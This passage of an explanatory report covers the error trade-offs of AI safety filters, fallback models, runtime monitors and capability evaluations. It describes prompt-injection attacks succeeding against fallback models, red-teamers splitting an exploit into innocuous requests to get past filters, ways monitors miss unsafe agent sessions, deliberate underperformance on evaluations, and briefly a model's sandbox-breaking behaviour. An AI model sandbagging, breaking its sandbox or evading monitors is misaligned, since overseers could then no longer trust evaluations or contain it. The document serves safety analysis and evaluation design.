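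A single false alarm can have lasting effects. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that after a fallback, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. The filter may then flag the original request again if it is still in the conversation. The filter also checks files, search results and other material the model takes in, so it can block a user over text that someone else wrote.

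### When the fallback is the weaker defense

Handing a suspicious request to another model can create a new way for attackers to succeed. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1, with its filters on, against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an agent reads, such as a web page. paddo reports the results from the model's system card. In one coding test, the filters sent 64% of requests to fallback models, and every successful attack was against one of those models rather than in the 2,826 replies from Fable 5.1 itself. In a test of agents operating a computer, 21 of the 29 successful attacks were against a fallback model.

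This comparison probably makes the fallback models look worse than they are, since the filters presumably sent them the most aggressive attacks. But flagging a case still doesn't make it safe if the fallback is easier to manipulate. Anthropic reports a similar effect on general behavior, in a passage that paddo quotes. Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks scored slightly worse on alignment than Mythos 5.1 alone, because a fallback sometimes complied where Mythos would have declined.

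A designer therefore has to measure misses for the whole system, including the fallback. Opus 4.8 is a sensible fallback for requests about writing exploits because it is worse at writing them, but it is a poor one for an agent under attack, which needs the model most resistant to manipulation.

### What over-refusal benchmarks measure

Researchers have built test sets to count false alarms. XSTest, from 2023, contains harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process, alongside truly unsafe prompts for comparison. OR-Bench, from 2024, expanded the idea to about 80,000 machine-generated prompts.

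Anthropic runs its own version of this test in seven languages and 16 policy areas. The table gives the September 2026 results. "API" means the model without added instructions, and "claude.ai" means the consumer product, whose system prompt adds safety instructions.

| Model | Helped with harmful prompts, API | Helped with harmful prompts, claude.ai | Refused harmless prompts, API | Refused harmless prompts, claude.ai |
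|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fable 5.1 | 5.33% | 0.47% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Fable 5 | 3.06% | 0.46% | 0.01% | 0.59% |
| Opus 5 | 3.66% | 1.46% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.33% | 0.80% | 0.59% | 1.54% |

The system prompt moves every model toward certifying safety. For Fable 5.1, it prevents nearly five misses per 100 harmful prompts and adds about one false alarm per 300 harmless ones. That is a far better trade-off than most of the threshold changes described earlier, partly because Anthropic chose test prompts that are clearly harmful or clearly harmless.

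These results are weak evidence of how often Fable users get refused, because Anthropic ran the tests without the production filters. Fable 5 by itself refused fewer than 1% of harmless prompts, but the filters around it blocked almost all biology requests at launch. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Vals AI saw the complete system refuse nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. When a separate filter does most of the refusing, an over-refusal score for the model alone misses most of the harmless requests that get blocked. A useful benchmark would test the whole product, report results by profession, and include ambiguous requests.

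### The cost to security defenders

There is little systematic evidence about how Fable's filters affect people who defend computer systems. paddo cites a user who found Fable unusable for writing rules to detect attacks, even after joining Anthropic's program for verified security workers. paddo also mentions incident responders at the AI company Hugging Face, who found that guardrails could not distinguish defenders from attackers. These anecdotes show that the problem exists but don't establish how common it is.

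Anthropic's own documents suggest that false alarms are common in cybersecurity. According to the help page, users should expect "high fallback rates" on routine cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic also charges for some refusals in biology, distillation and AI development, where its false-alarm rates are lowest, but not for refusals in other categories. This implies that the cybersecurity filter has a higher false-alarm rate. In tests for the system card, Fable 5.1 blocked much less defensive coding than Fable 5, but more than Opus 5.

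How much a defender loses depends on the task. With safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 found a flaw in 78.7% of trials on one of Anthropic's tests, and Opus 5 did so in 79.4%. A defender who only needs to find flaws would have lost almost nothing on that test by using Opus 5. But when given known crashes in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5.1 produced a working exploit in 98.0% of trials and Opus 5 in only 52.4%. Using Opus 5 is therefore a large loss for both attackers and penetration testers who have to prove that a flaw is exploitable.

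Newer models differ more in how well they find flaws. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 without safeguards. A Mozilla engineer said that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the results of Mythos 5.1 in Mozilla's scans. The harm from false alarms includes flaws that defenders leave unfixed because a filter blocked the better model, though nobody appears to have measured it.

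### Anthropic's case for releasing early

Anthropic argues that a very broad filter let it release Fable 5 sooner, because waiting for a more precise biology filter would have delayed general access by "weeks or months". With the broad filter, people who had nothing to do with biology could use the model during that time.

This argument is strong when the alternative is a delay. A programmer got the new model earlier, and a biologist whose questions went to Opus 4.8 was no worse off than if the release had been delayed, because Opus 4.8 had been Anthropic's best generally available model. The main exceptions were users whose harmless work the filters interrupted without a fallback, though they could still choose Opus 4.8.

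The argument weakens the longer the margin stays in place. Anthropic narrowed the biology filter for everyday questions after about eight weeks, which fits its estimate, but Fable 5.2 still blocked most biology research five months after the launch. A comparison with "weeks or months" of delay cannot justify a restriction that has no end date. Anthropic would have to defend the block on research by arguing that the danger is still too great. It also makes that argument, citing tests that suggest Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon.

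Anthropic also tried to launch quickly with some safeguards that users could not see. Willison (2026) quotes the company's explanation that attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, whereas an invisible one can be narrower and cause very few false alarms. Anthropic apologized within days and called this the wrong tradeoff. Hiding a filter may reduce false alarms, but it makes each one worse because users don't know to rephrase the question, appeal or try another model.

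### Better classifiers

A better classifier helps when something in the request distinguishes a harmless user from a harmful one, as in many everyday biology questions. The August 2026 update, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85%, relied on new rules that describe harmless uses in detail. Anthropic asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the rules. After the update, users could ask Fable 5 about lab results, symptoms and schoolwork, and health workers could get more help with clinical tasks.

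The update did not loosen restrictions on virology, toxicology or molecular design. In those fields, the text of a request often doesn't show its purpose, so a classifier can identify the request perfectly and still be unable to determine whether it should be answered. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, from components of snake venom that make blood pressure collapse.

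Later updates reduced blocking further. Anthropic estimated that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filter would intervene about 60% less often per session of its coding tool than Fable 5's earlier filter. Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests and 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1. If the reductions multiply, cybersecurity blocks are down to about 16% of their earlier level and biology blocks to about 9%.

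Those totals overstate how much the classifiers themselves improved. Part of the reduction for Fable 5.1 came from a policy change that allowed requests to find vulnerabilities in source code. The mix of requests can also change if users whose biology questions are repeatedly blocked take them elsewhere. And fewer blocks could mean fewer false alarms, more misses, or both. Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's. It published more detail for Fable 5.1, reporting that an automated attacker did about as well against the new filter as against Fable 5's. The attacker could make 400 calls per attempt and, after each block, go back and try a different approach.

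### Verified access

Information about the user may reveal a request's purpose when the request itself does not. Anthropic acknowledges that legitimate and harmful high-risk requests differ in who is doing the work and what authorization they have.

Verifying users changes the base rate of harmful requests. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, a filter should block any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. If 1 in 200 requests from the public for a certain kind of exploit comes from an attacker, the chance is 0.5% and the filter should block them all. If only 1 in 20,000 such requests from verified security companies is malicious, the chance is 0.005% and the filter should allow them. Because the text of the requests is identical, a filter that reads only the text could not treat the two groups differently, however well it reads.

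Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program gives security teams models with fewer cybersecurity restrictions, and its Life Sciences Verification Program does the same for biology. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the model of the same name among those that security teams can apply to use. The other safeguards still apply to biologists who gain access through the life sciences program.

Verified access came later than the restrictions it was meant to ease. When Fable 5.1 launched in September 2026, the life sciences program had only just enrolled its first participants, all in US organizations, and the cybersecurity program did not yet include Mythos. By November, Anthropic had expanded both programs, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Such programs tend to suit established organizations, because a student, a volunteer who maintains open-source software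 or a small hospital abroad may have an equally good reason to ask but find it harder to prove. Verification also creates a new kind of miss, because an attacker who steals a verified account or works for a verified company gets past the filter more easily.

### Partial answers

When a request has a useful part that is fairly safe and a dangerous part that the user may not need, a model can answer the first and withhold the second. OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in 2025, to do this and calls the results "safe completions". Anthropic applies the same idea to a whole category of requests by allowing Fable 5.1 to find vulnerabilities but not write exploits for them. Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code with Mythos and reports the flaws, also applies this idea. Customers get the stronger model's findings but cannot give it arbitrary instructions.

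A partial answer makes a false alarm less harmful because a legitimate user still gets some help, but the model may misjudge what to withhold. In Anthropic's test of harmful prompts, Fable 5.1 sometimes refused the explicit request and then supplied related practical detail. For example, it declined to give an injection dose for an illegal drug but explained how to inject more safely. Anthropic deliberately graded strictly and counted many such replies as misses, even when they discouraged drug use, though a public health worker might have judged them acceptable.

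An attacker can also collect several acceptable answers and combine them. Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to attack Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards, and the company's testers sent more than 6,500 requests in about 74 hours of testing. They never got a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In ten sessions, they split the job into requests that each looked defensive or educational, such as explaining a type of flaw or writing a test for a repair. Fable 5.1 answered these requests, which didn't reveal the target or the overall goal. In four of those sessions, a less capable model supplied the steps needed to turn the answers into a working exploit.

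Anthropic expects that less capable models could have produced comparable results without Fable's help. If so, Fable's partial answers added little. Blocking those answers would have meant refusing ordinary repair work and teaching. A filter that judges each request separately has no better option, because the harmful purpose is visible only across the requests as a group.

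## Monitors that raise alarms during use

A monitor that follows a whole conversation or task can detect harm that no single request reveals. It also has many chances to flag harmless work, and each false alarm may stop an agent or take up a reviewer's time. Designers therefore usually cap the false-alarm rate and catch as much harm as they can within that cap, but this puts no limit on the miss rate.

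### Why false alarms usually come first

The priority on limiting false alarms predates AI. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) describes classical change detection, which monitors a stream of data for a shift away from normal. The operator sets the alarm level to limit false alarms while conditions are normal and, within that limit, tries to detect a real change as quickly as possible.

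False alarms matter so much with AI systems mainly because harm is rare. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They chose the threshold that minimized a weighted sum of the two error rates, in which the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic counted 10 times as much as the miss rate.

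Giving the false-alarm rate 10 times the weight of the miss rate still treats a miss as worse than a false alarm when attacks are rare. If 0.1% of prompts are attacks, there are 999 harmless prompts for every attack, so this weighting treats one miss as about 100 times as bad as one false alarm.

The team originally gave the false-alarm rate 50 times the weight. The table shows how the change affected the probe design they chose for further study.

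| | Weighted 50 times | Weighted 10 times |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 2.0% | 6.7% |
| Plain attacks missed | 16.7% | 8.6% |
| Attacks that escalate over several turns missed | 39.4% | 26.3% |
| Attacks disguised by another model missed | 69.6% | 42.5% |

Kramár and colleagues dropped the heavier weighting because it led to so many misses. It produced fewer false alarms than the version they kept, so a cap on false alarms alone would not have given them a reason to drop it.

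### The reviewer's workload

Suppose a company runs 100,000 agent sessions a day, of which 100 are unsafe. A reviewer needs 10 minutes for each alarm, so they can handle 48 in an eight-hour day. At one threshold, the monitor catches 80% of unsafe sessions and has a 5% false-alarm rate. At a stricter threshold, it catches 50% and has a 0.5% false-alarm rate.

| | 5% false alarms | 0.5% false alarms |
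|---|---:|---:|
| False alarms a day | 4,995 | 500 |
| Unsafe sessions caught | 80 | 50 |
| Unsafe sessions missed | 20 | 50 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 1.6% | 9.1% |
| Reviewers needed | 106 | 12 |

Catching the extra 30 unsafe sessions takes 94 more reviewers, or about 25 hours of work per extra session. If the company has only 12 reviewers, the higher false-alarm rate can reduce the number of unsafe sessions they find. They could read 576 of the 5,075 alarms, and if they picked them at random, they would find about 9 unsafe sessions instead of 50. Reading the most suspicious alarms first would avoid this loss, but would have much the same effect as using the stricter threshold.

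*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examined 510 alarms from four combinations of agent monitor and dataset. Between 39% and 58% of the alarms were raised on safe runs. Unsafe runs are presumably much rarer in ordinary use than in these datasets, so a larger share of alarms would be false there. True and false alarms were mixed when sorted by the monitor's score, so a different threshold would not have separated them.

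Their remedy is a second model that ranks the alarms so that reviewers can clear the likely false ones first. It learns from a small set of runs that people have confirmed as safe. When reviewers could check only 5% of the alarms, it found a third more false alarms than the best existing method. It doesn't reduce misses, because it ranks only the runs that the monitor flagged.

Frequent alarms can also make reviewers careless. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, long asked users by default to approve commands and file changes, so users saw a constant stream of mostly harmless requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.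 An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than real users. But real users approve 97% of such requests, which suggests that many of them aren't reading closely either. The testers also added little as a backup to the classifier, refusing only 6 of the 116 commands it would have allowed.

### A monitor with one threshold

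Schirmer and colleagues study a simple monitor in which a second model, the verifier, scores the output's safety after every step. The monitor raises an alarm the first time a score falls below a fixed threshold. A step can be a fragment of a word, a line of reasoning or a reply in a conversation. If the threshold is 0.5 and the scores are 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.7, the monitor raises the alarm at the third step, and the later rise to 0.7 doesn't cancel it.

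The developer needs only the lowest score in each labelled sequence to calibrate the monitor, because a sequence sets off an alarm exactly when its lowest score is below the threshold. Each sequence then counts as one case, so the developer can use conformal risk control or an upper confidence bound as usual.

With 99 safe sequences and a 5% cap on the average false-alarm rate, the threshold is the fifth-lowest of the 99 minimums, so 4 of the safe sequences would set off an alarm. To cap misses instead, the developer uses 99 unsafe sequences and places the threshold just above the fifth-highest minimum, so 4 of them would pass without an alarm.

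The same threshold applies at every step, so a long conversation is more likely to dip below it at some point than a short one. False alarms may therefore be concentrated among people with long tasks, even when the overall rate is within the cap.

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) instead accumulates evidence over several steps. After each step, the method estimates how many times more likely the scores so far would be in a failing run than in a successful one. It raises an alarm when this ratio exceeds a limit. If the estimated ratio were exact, a limit of 20 would keep the chance of any false alarm during a successful run at or below 5%, however long the run.

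Suppose each suspicious score is three times as likely in a failing run as in a successful one, regardless of the earlier scores. The likelihood ratio is 9 after two such scores and 27 after three, so the alarm comes at the third. The simpler monitor would raise an alarm at the first score if it was low enough.

### What the monitor catches

Schirmer and colleagues tested both approaches on three datasets. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, the monitors had to catch wrong solutions by Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, and Mistral-7B, which solved 26%. FineHarm contains single exchanges with harmful and harmless replies. Anthropic's red-teaming data contains longer conversations in which people tried to get harmful answers from a model.

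False alarms stayed within the cap with one exception. A version of e-valuator that relied on the theoretical limit exceeded caps of 5% and 10% on Mistral's solutions, presumably because it has to estimate the ratio. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary of the study, gives approximate results for a 20% cap. The last two columns show how much of the sequence had passed, on average, when a correct alarm came.

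| | Caught, one threshold | Caught, e-valuator | Alarm point, one threshold | Alarm point, e-valuator |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MATH, Mistral-7B | 80% | 80% | 35% | 40% |
| MATH, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 76% | 40% | 49% |
| FineHarm | 99.5% | About the same | 14% | About the same |
| Red-teaming data | 32% | 54% | 26% | 55% |

The false-alarm guarantee held on both FineHarm and the red-teaming data, but the simple monitor caught nearly every harmful output in FineHarm and only 32% in the red-teaming data. That is a weak result, since raising an alarm on a random 20% of conversations would have caught 20%. Detection on the red-teaming data stayed below 80% even with looser caps on false alarms.

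The difference is probably due mostly to the verifier. For FineHarm, the researchers used a model trained to spot harm in that dataset as the text unfolds. For the red-teaming data, they used Llama Guard, a general-purpose filter. In another test, they replaced the mathematics verifier with the probability that Mistral itself gave to each word fragment, which requires no extra computation. At a false-alarm rate of about 30%, the detection rate fell from over 90% to around 50%.

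These caps are also loose for a product that many people use. A 20% cap lets the monitor interrupt one in five harmless conversations.

### How early the alarm comes

Detection delay is the share of a sequence that has passed when the monitor raises a correct alarm. An alarm after the harmful step can't prevent the harm. Schirmer and colleagues' simple monitor was usually faster than e-valuator, but the comparison can mislead because it leaves out the sequences that each monitor missed. On the red-teaming data, the simple monitor may have caught mainly the conversations that turned harmful early, while e-valuator also caught some that developed slowly. Detection delay also doesn't show whether the alarm came before the harmful reply.

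A monitor can have a high detection rate and still be of little use if its alarms come too late. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor to predict whether an agent would fail at its task, a broader problem than unsafe behavior. They used successful runs to set thresholds for a 10% false-alarm rate. On three of their four benchmarks, two older methods caught 81% to 100% of failing runs on average, but their alarms came just before the run ended. PrefixGuard caught 56% to 93% across the four benchmarks and gave noticeably earlier warnings. In one failed run of 20 steps, its first alarm came at step 13.

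Some monitors review a session only after it ends. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents reads each completed session and sends suspicious cases to people. Such a monitor can use the complete record and never interrupts anyone, but it can only help to repair damage or prevent a repeat. It still needs to raise few false alarms, because people have to read what it flags.

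### Why AUROC cannot settle the direction

Researchers often summarize a monitor with the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe case scores as more dangerous than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(*S*_unsafe > *S*_safe) + ½P(*S*_unsafe = *S*_safe).

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means some threshold separates the two groups perfectly. But the AUROC averages over all pairs of cases, while an operator uses one threshold, so one of two monitors with the same AUROC can be better for limiting false alarms and the other for limiting misses.

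Two monitors can make opposite errors and both have an AUROC of 0.92. Monitor A might score 8% of safe cases as more dangerous than every unsafe case, and all other safe cases as less dangerous than every unsafe one. Monitor B might score 8% of unsafe cases as less dangerous than every safe case, and all other unsafe cases as more dangerous than every safe one.

| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---:|---:|
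| Unsafe cases caught with false alarms capped at 5% | 0% | 92% |
| False alarms with misses capped at 5% | 8% | 100% |

Monitor A is useless under the cap on false alarms but works fairly well under the cap on misses. Monitor B is excellent under the cap on false alarms but has to flag everything to meet the cap on misses. A developer first has to choose which error to cap, then compare monitors under that cap.

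Gao found a real case of a high AUROC with no detections. An agent based on the small model Qwen2.5-7B worked on tasks from AgentDojo, the benchmark of attacks through hidden instructions. After the agent read an attack, each monitor predicted whether the agent would carry out the attacker's goal. The agent attempted each case ten times. Gao counted a false alarm if any safe attempt in a case set off the monitor, and a detection if any unsafe attempt did.

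One monitor, which used an average of the agent's internal activations, had an AUROC of 0.922 across individual attempts. With its threshold set to cap false alarms at 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases that included an unsafe attempt. With a 10% cap, it caught four. It raised no false alarms at either setting, so it would have looked perfect if judged only by its false-alarm guarantee.

Two other monitors exceeded the cap instead. One read the activations only at the end of the agent's input, and the other combined them with the visible text. At the setting meant to allow 10% false alarms, their false-alarm rates were 18.7% and 20.0%, and they caught 20 and 22 of the 38 unsafe cases. Gao calculates that a false-alarm rate of 18.7% or more would have had only about a 0.2% chance of occurring if the test and calibration cases had come from the same distribution. The two sets contained different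 tasks, which was apparently enough to break the guarantee.

The AgentDojo test was small, with 38 unsafe cases instead of the 40 that Gao had required in advance. The results also depend on counting ten attempts as one case. Each case then has ten chances to produce a false alarm, so the threshold has to be stricter. At the 5% setting, a monitor that used only visible information caught 5 of 14 unsafe cases when Gao counted one attempt per case, but 2 of 38 when he counted ten.

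On ST-WebAgentBench, a set of tasks for web-browsing agents, a monitor that predicted task failure had an AUROC of 0.874. But Gao had only 23 independent calibration cases, fewer than the 29 needed to cap the false-alarm rate at 10% with 95% confidence. The method could not certify any threshold, so the monitor never raised an alarm. Gao reports this as an abstention rather than a false-alarm rate of zero.

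Monitors based on activations did better on two other tasks. With false alarms capped at 5%, the best monitor for high-stakes conversations caught 64% of them, and the best monitor for predicting refusals caught 72%. In an exploratory test on refusals, Gao also trained a monitor to do well only at false-alarm rates up to 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but under the 10% cap it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. This shows that a monitor can become more useful at the false-alarm rate where it is used while its AUROC gets worse. The method isn't reliable, though, because a version aimed at the 5% cap caught fewer refusals than before.

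### When a monitor should limit misses

The case for capping false alarms is weak when an alarm only triggers a second check that takes few resources. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier that replaced most approval requests. Like the weapons filter described earlier, it is a cascade. Its quick first stage leans toward blocking, and a slower second stage reviews what the first one flags.

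| | Harmless actions blocked | Real dangerous actions missed | Simulated data theft missed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Most of the first stage's false alarms lead only to some extra computation. The second stage removes nearly all of them but lets more of the dangerous actions through. The 17% figure is based on only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 8% to 30%.

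Anthropic also made the remaining false alarms less disruptive. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. The system asks a person to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. If a session has 100 checked actions and errors are independent, a 0.4% false alarm rate per action means that about a third of harmless sessions will have at least one. That would be too many if each false alarm ended the session, but it is acceptable if the agent only has to retry.

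Kramár and colleagues also combined their probe with a language model. The probe decides the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to the language model. The combination missed fewer attacks than the language model alone, and used the language model for less than 10% of prompts.

Capping misses also makes sense when a session is already under suspicion or an action can't be undone, as discussed earlier. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to important systems themselves.

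In an appendix, Schirmer and colleagues calibrated their monitor to cap the miss rate on the mathematics problems. The miss rate stayed within the cap, but strict caps led to many false alarms, especially with Claude Haiku 4.5. They link this to Claude's larger share of correct solutions, but that cannot fully explain it because the false-alarm rate is calculated only among correct solutions. A stronger model's wrong solutions may look more like its correct ones, and there were also fewer of them to calibrate on.

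Schirmer and colleagues write that sequential tests such as e-valuator can control only false alarms, but Sadhuka and colleagues point out that a user can cap misses with the same technique by swapping the two hypotheses. The monitor then certifies runs as safe, so any run it never clears counts as flagged. For an agent at work, that would mean holding its actions until the monitor clears the run. An operator could limit the disruption by holding only irreversible actions.

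## Capability evaluations: showing a danger and ruling it out

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests the model as a whole, whereas a filter or monitor classifies one request or session. Testers may use the evaluation to flag risk by showing that the model has a capability (ruling it in), or to certify safety by showing that the model lacks it (ruling it out).

A model's success on a capability test is usually stronger evidence than its failure. A model that breaks into a test network on its own can break into similar networks, but one that fails may lack the skill, or the testers may have written a clumsy prompt or left out a tool it needed. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, calls this limit a common observation and quotes Barnett and Thiergart, who wrote in 2024 that evaluations "can establish lower bounds on AI capabilities" but not upper bounds. Bross made the same point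 about safety in general.

A success can also mislead, and preventing that can make a failure less informative. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal et al., 2025) describes a test in which a model has to exploit a security flaw in a program. If the flaw was in the training data, the model may solve the task from memory, which doesn't show that it could find a new one. If the flaw is more recent, the model may look it up online. The testers can cut off internet access, but real attackers have it, so a failure is then weaker evidence about what an attacker could do.

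### The inability argument

The simplest case for releasing a model is that it is too weak to do serious harm, even without safeguards. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) apply this inability argument to cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*.

The developer starts with a specific threat, such as a model that enables a technical person with no security training to attack critical infrastructure as well as a "cybersecurity apprentice" could. The developer then picks proxy tasks that need similar skills but are safe to run. For this threat, the tasks are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver exploits a weakness to find a hidden piece of text. Testers measure how well the model does, alone or helping a person, and compare the result with the scores of human apprentices. If the result is lower, the developer concludes that the model cannot provide that kind of help.

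Ruling out a danger because a model failed the test tasks requires five premises: the tasks cover the threat, they are easier than carrying out the threat, the model did not deliberately underperform, the testers drew out its full ability, and it will remain unable to do the tasks.

To rule out a danger, an evaluation's tasks must cover the threat. Nobody can test every attack, so Goemans and colleagues suggest testing at least the easiest ones. A model that cannot help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. But this ranking of difficulty is based on human experience, and attacks that are hard for people may be easy for a model. The list of attacks may also have gaps, because governments keep some methods secret and nobody can list attacks that don't exist yet. For new kinds of attack, their template relies on monitoring after release, which may come too late if anyone can download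 the model. Commercial pressure also gives evaluators a reason to choose tasks that the model does badly.

**The test tasks are easier than the real ones.** Testers cannot let an amateur try to build a biological weapon. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) points out that they can instead give the model a multiple-choice test on making a pathogen. A model that fails basic questions probably cannot guide someone through the work, so an easy test is useful for ruling out the capability. Passing it proves little, because knowing the answers is only part of the job. Failing does not rule out the capability if the test is harder than the real task. For example, a test may require the model to complete every step alone, while a real attacker could do the steps that the model gets wrong.

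To help set the pass mark, Goemans and colleagues want experiments that measure how non-experts and apprentices score with only a web search, but they warn that study participants may be less determined than attackers.

Failing a test shows that a model lacks a dangerous capability only if the model performed as well as it could. Safety training teaches models to refuse dangerous requests, so a refusal is not evidence of inability. Shah and colleagues note that further training can easily remove such safeguards from a stolen or openly released model, so testers should evaluate a version without them. A model could also underperform on purpose, and Mahran proves that no test of behavior alone can expose a model that exactly imitates a weaker one.

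An AI system that lacks a dangerous capability when tested may not lack it later. *Safety Cases* (2024), an overview of ways to argue that an AI system is safe, includes the premise that the system will remain incapable even as it learns or as people modify it during deployment. But someone may discover a better way to prompt the model months after release, and every user can then adopt it. A result that rules out a capability should therefore have an expiry date.

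### The elicitation gap

The remaining premise is that the testers drew out the model's full ability. Elicitation means getting the best performance from a model through better prompts, tools, more computing time or extra training. The elicitation gap is the difference between the performance testers obtain and what the model could do with more elicitation. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a claim about what a model can do is only a claim about one test configuration unless it comes with a description of the elicitation.

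The gap can be large. Shah and colleagues cite work by Glazunov and Brand, who improved performance on parts of CyberSecEval 2, a cybersecurity benchmark, by up to 20 times with methods such as tool use and step-by-step reasoning. A 20-fold improvement could mean that a model solves 80% of tasks instead of 4%.

Testers have no obvious stopping point, because more work will nearly always improve the score a little. Goemans and colleagues recommend revising the prompts, tools and training on a separate set of practice tasks until no failure looks accidental and further effort brings little gain. The right amount of effort also depends on the attacker. A lone amateur may only write a few prompts, while a government may train the model on a private database of software flaws that the testers have never seen. Shah and colleagues think that using more resources than any plausible attacker would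 probably be too conservative and a poor use of effort.

Developers often describe their methods for drawing out a model's dangerous abilities without showing that those methods are sufficient. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer's framework half marks on this point because it lists prompt engineering, fine-tuning and agentic tools but does not compare them with the effort that attackers would make. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) makes such a comparison for one risk. Google accepts that, for most dangerous abilities, outsiders may put more effort into drawing them out than its own testers do. But it doesn't expect anyone to put much more effort than Google into using its models for AI research, so for that risk it can also use its own experience as evidence.

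The argument fails if any of the five premises is false. If each has a 95% chance of being true and they are independent, the probability that all five are true is 77%. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as either true or false, and suggest that future versions attach probabilities.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that developers would rely on inability arguments at first but lose them as models improved. Anthropic's tests of Fable 5 suggest that this has begun to happen in biology.

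### What a run of failures can rule out

Even a well-designed test can miss an ability by chance. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the highest *p* still compatible with *n* failures at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05,

the same calculation as for a filter's miss rate. Since ln 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, the answer is

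*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand described in a medical journal in 1983. Under this rule, excluding a success rate of 1% takes 300 trials, and the exact formula gives 299.

Excluding a 1% success rate may not exclude the danger, because an attacker can try again. A model that succeeds 0.5% of the time could fail 299 tests in a row, but someone who runs it 500 times has a 92% chance of at least one success. Repeated tries help most when the attacker can recognize a success immediately. Attackers can quickly see whether an exploit works, so failed attempts waste little time. A flawed recipe for a pathogen may take weeks of laboratory work to expose, so a low success rate gives more protection there. Testers should consider how many tries an attacker could make when they choose which success rate to exclude.

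Repeated attempts at the same few tasks are also weaker evidence than their number suggests. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses a standard correction from survey statistics:

effective number of trials = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*],

where *m* is the number of attempts per group of related tasks and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. Suppose a developer runs 12 tasks 25 times each and sees no successes. With a correlation of 0.1, the 300 attempts are worth about 88. If the model either can or cannot do a given task, the correlation is 1 and the attempts are worth only 12. The developer could then say, with 95% confidence, only that the model can do fewer than 22% of tasks like these.

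### How much a clean result should change one's mind

Kaur measures the weight of a test result with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if the model is risky, divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. Multiplying the earlier odds that the model is risky by this ratio gives the new odds. If a risky model produces a harmful output at rate *p* and an acceptable one at half that rate, the ratio for a clean result is

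[(1 − *p*) / (1 − *p*/2)]ⁿ.

A model that responds harmfully to 0.1% of requests is 0.77 times as likely to give harmless replies to all 520 harmful requests in AdvBench as one that responds harmfully to 0.05%. Someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely would, after seeing 520 harmless replies, still put a 44% chance on the higher one. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.07 and the chance falls to about 7%.

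Kaur uses the cost rule to decide how much evidence is enough. If releasing a risky model is *L* times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds that the model is risky were *O* before the test, the developer should release it only if the likelihood ratio is at most 1/(*LO*). If *L* is 100 and the prior odds are even, a clean result has to cover at least 915 prompts when *p* is 1%, 9,204 when it is 0.1% and 92,097 when it is 0.01%.

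For sufficiently rare harms, the required test becomes impractical. With 100,000 independent trials, a clean result can halve the odds that the model is risky only if *p* is above about 1.4 in 100,000. Halving the odds is a weak standard, and cutting them to a tenth with the same number of trials requires *p* to be above about 4.6 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that for rarer harms, developers should look for other kinds of evidence instead of asking for larger benchmarks.

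### When a clean result outweighs a harmful one

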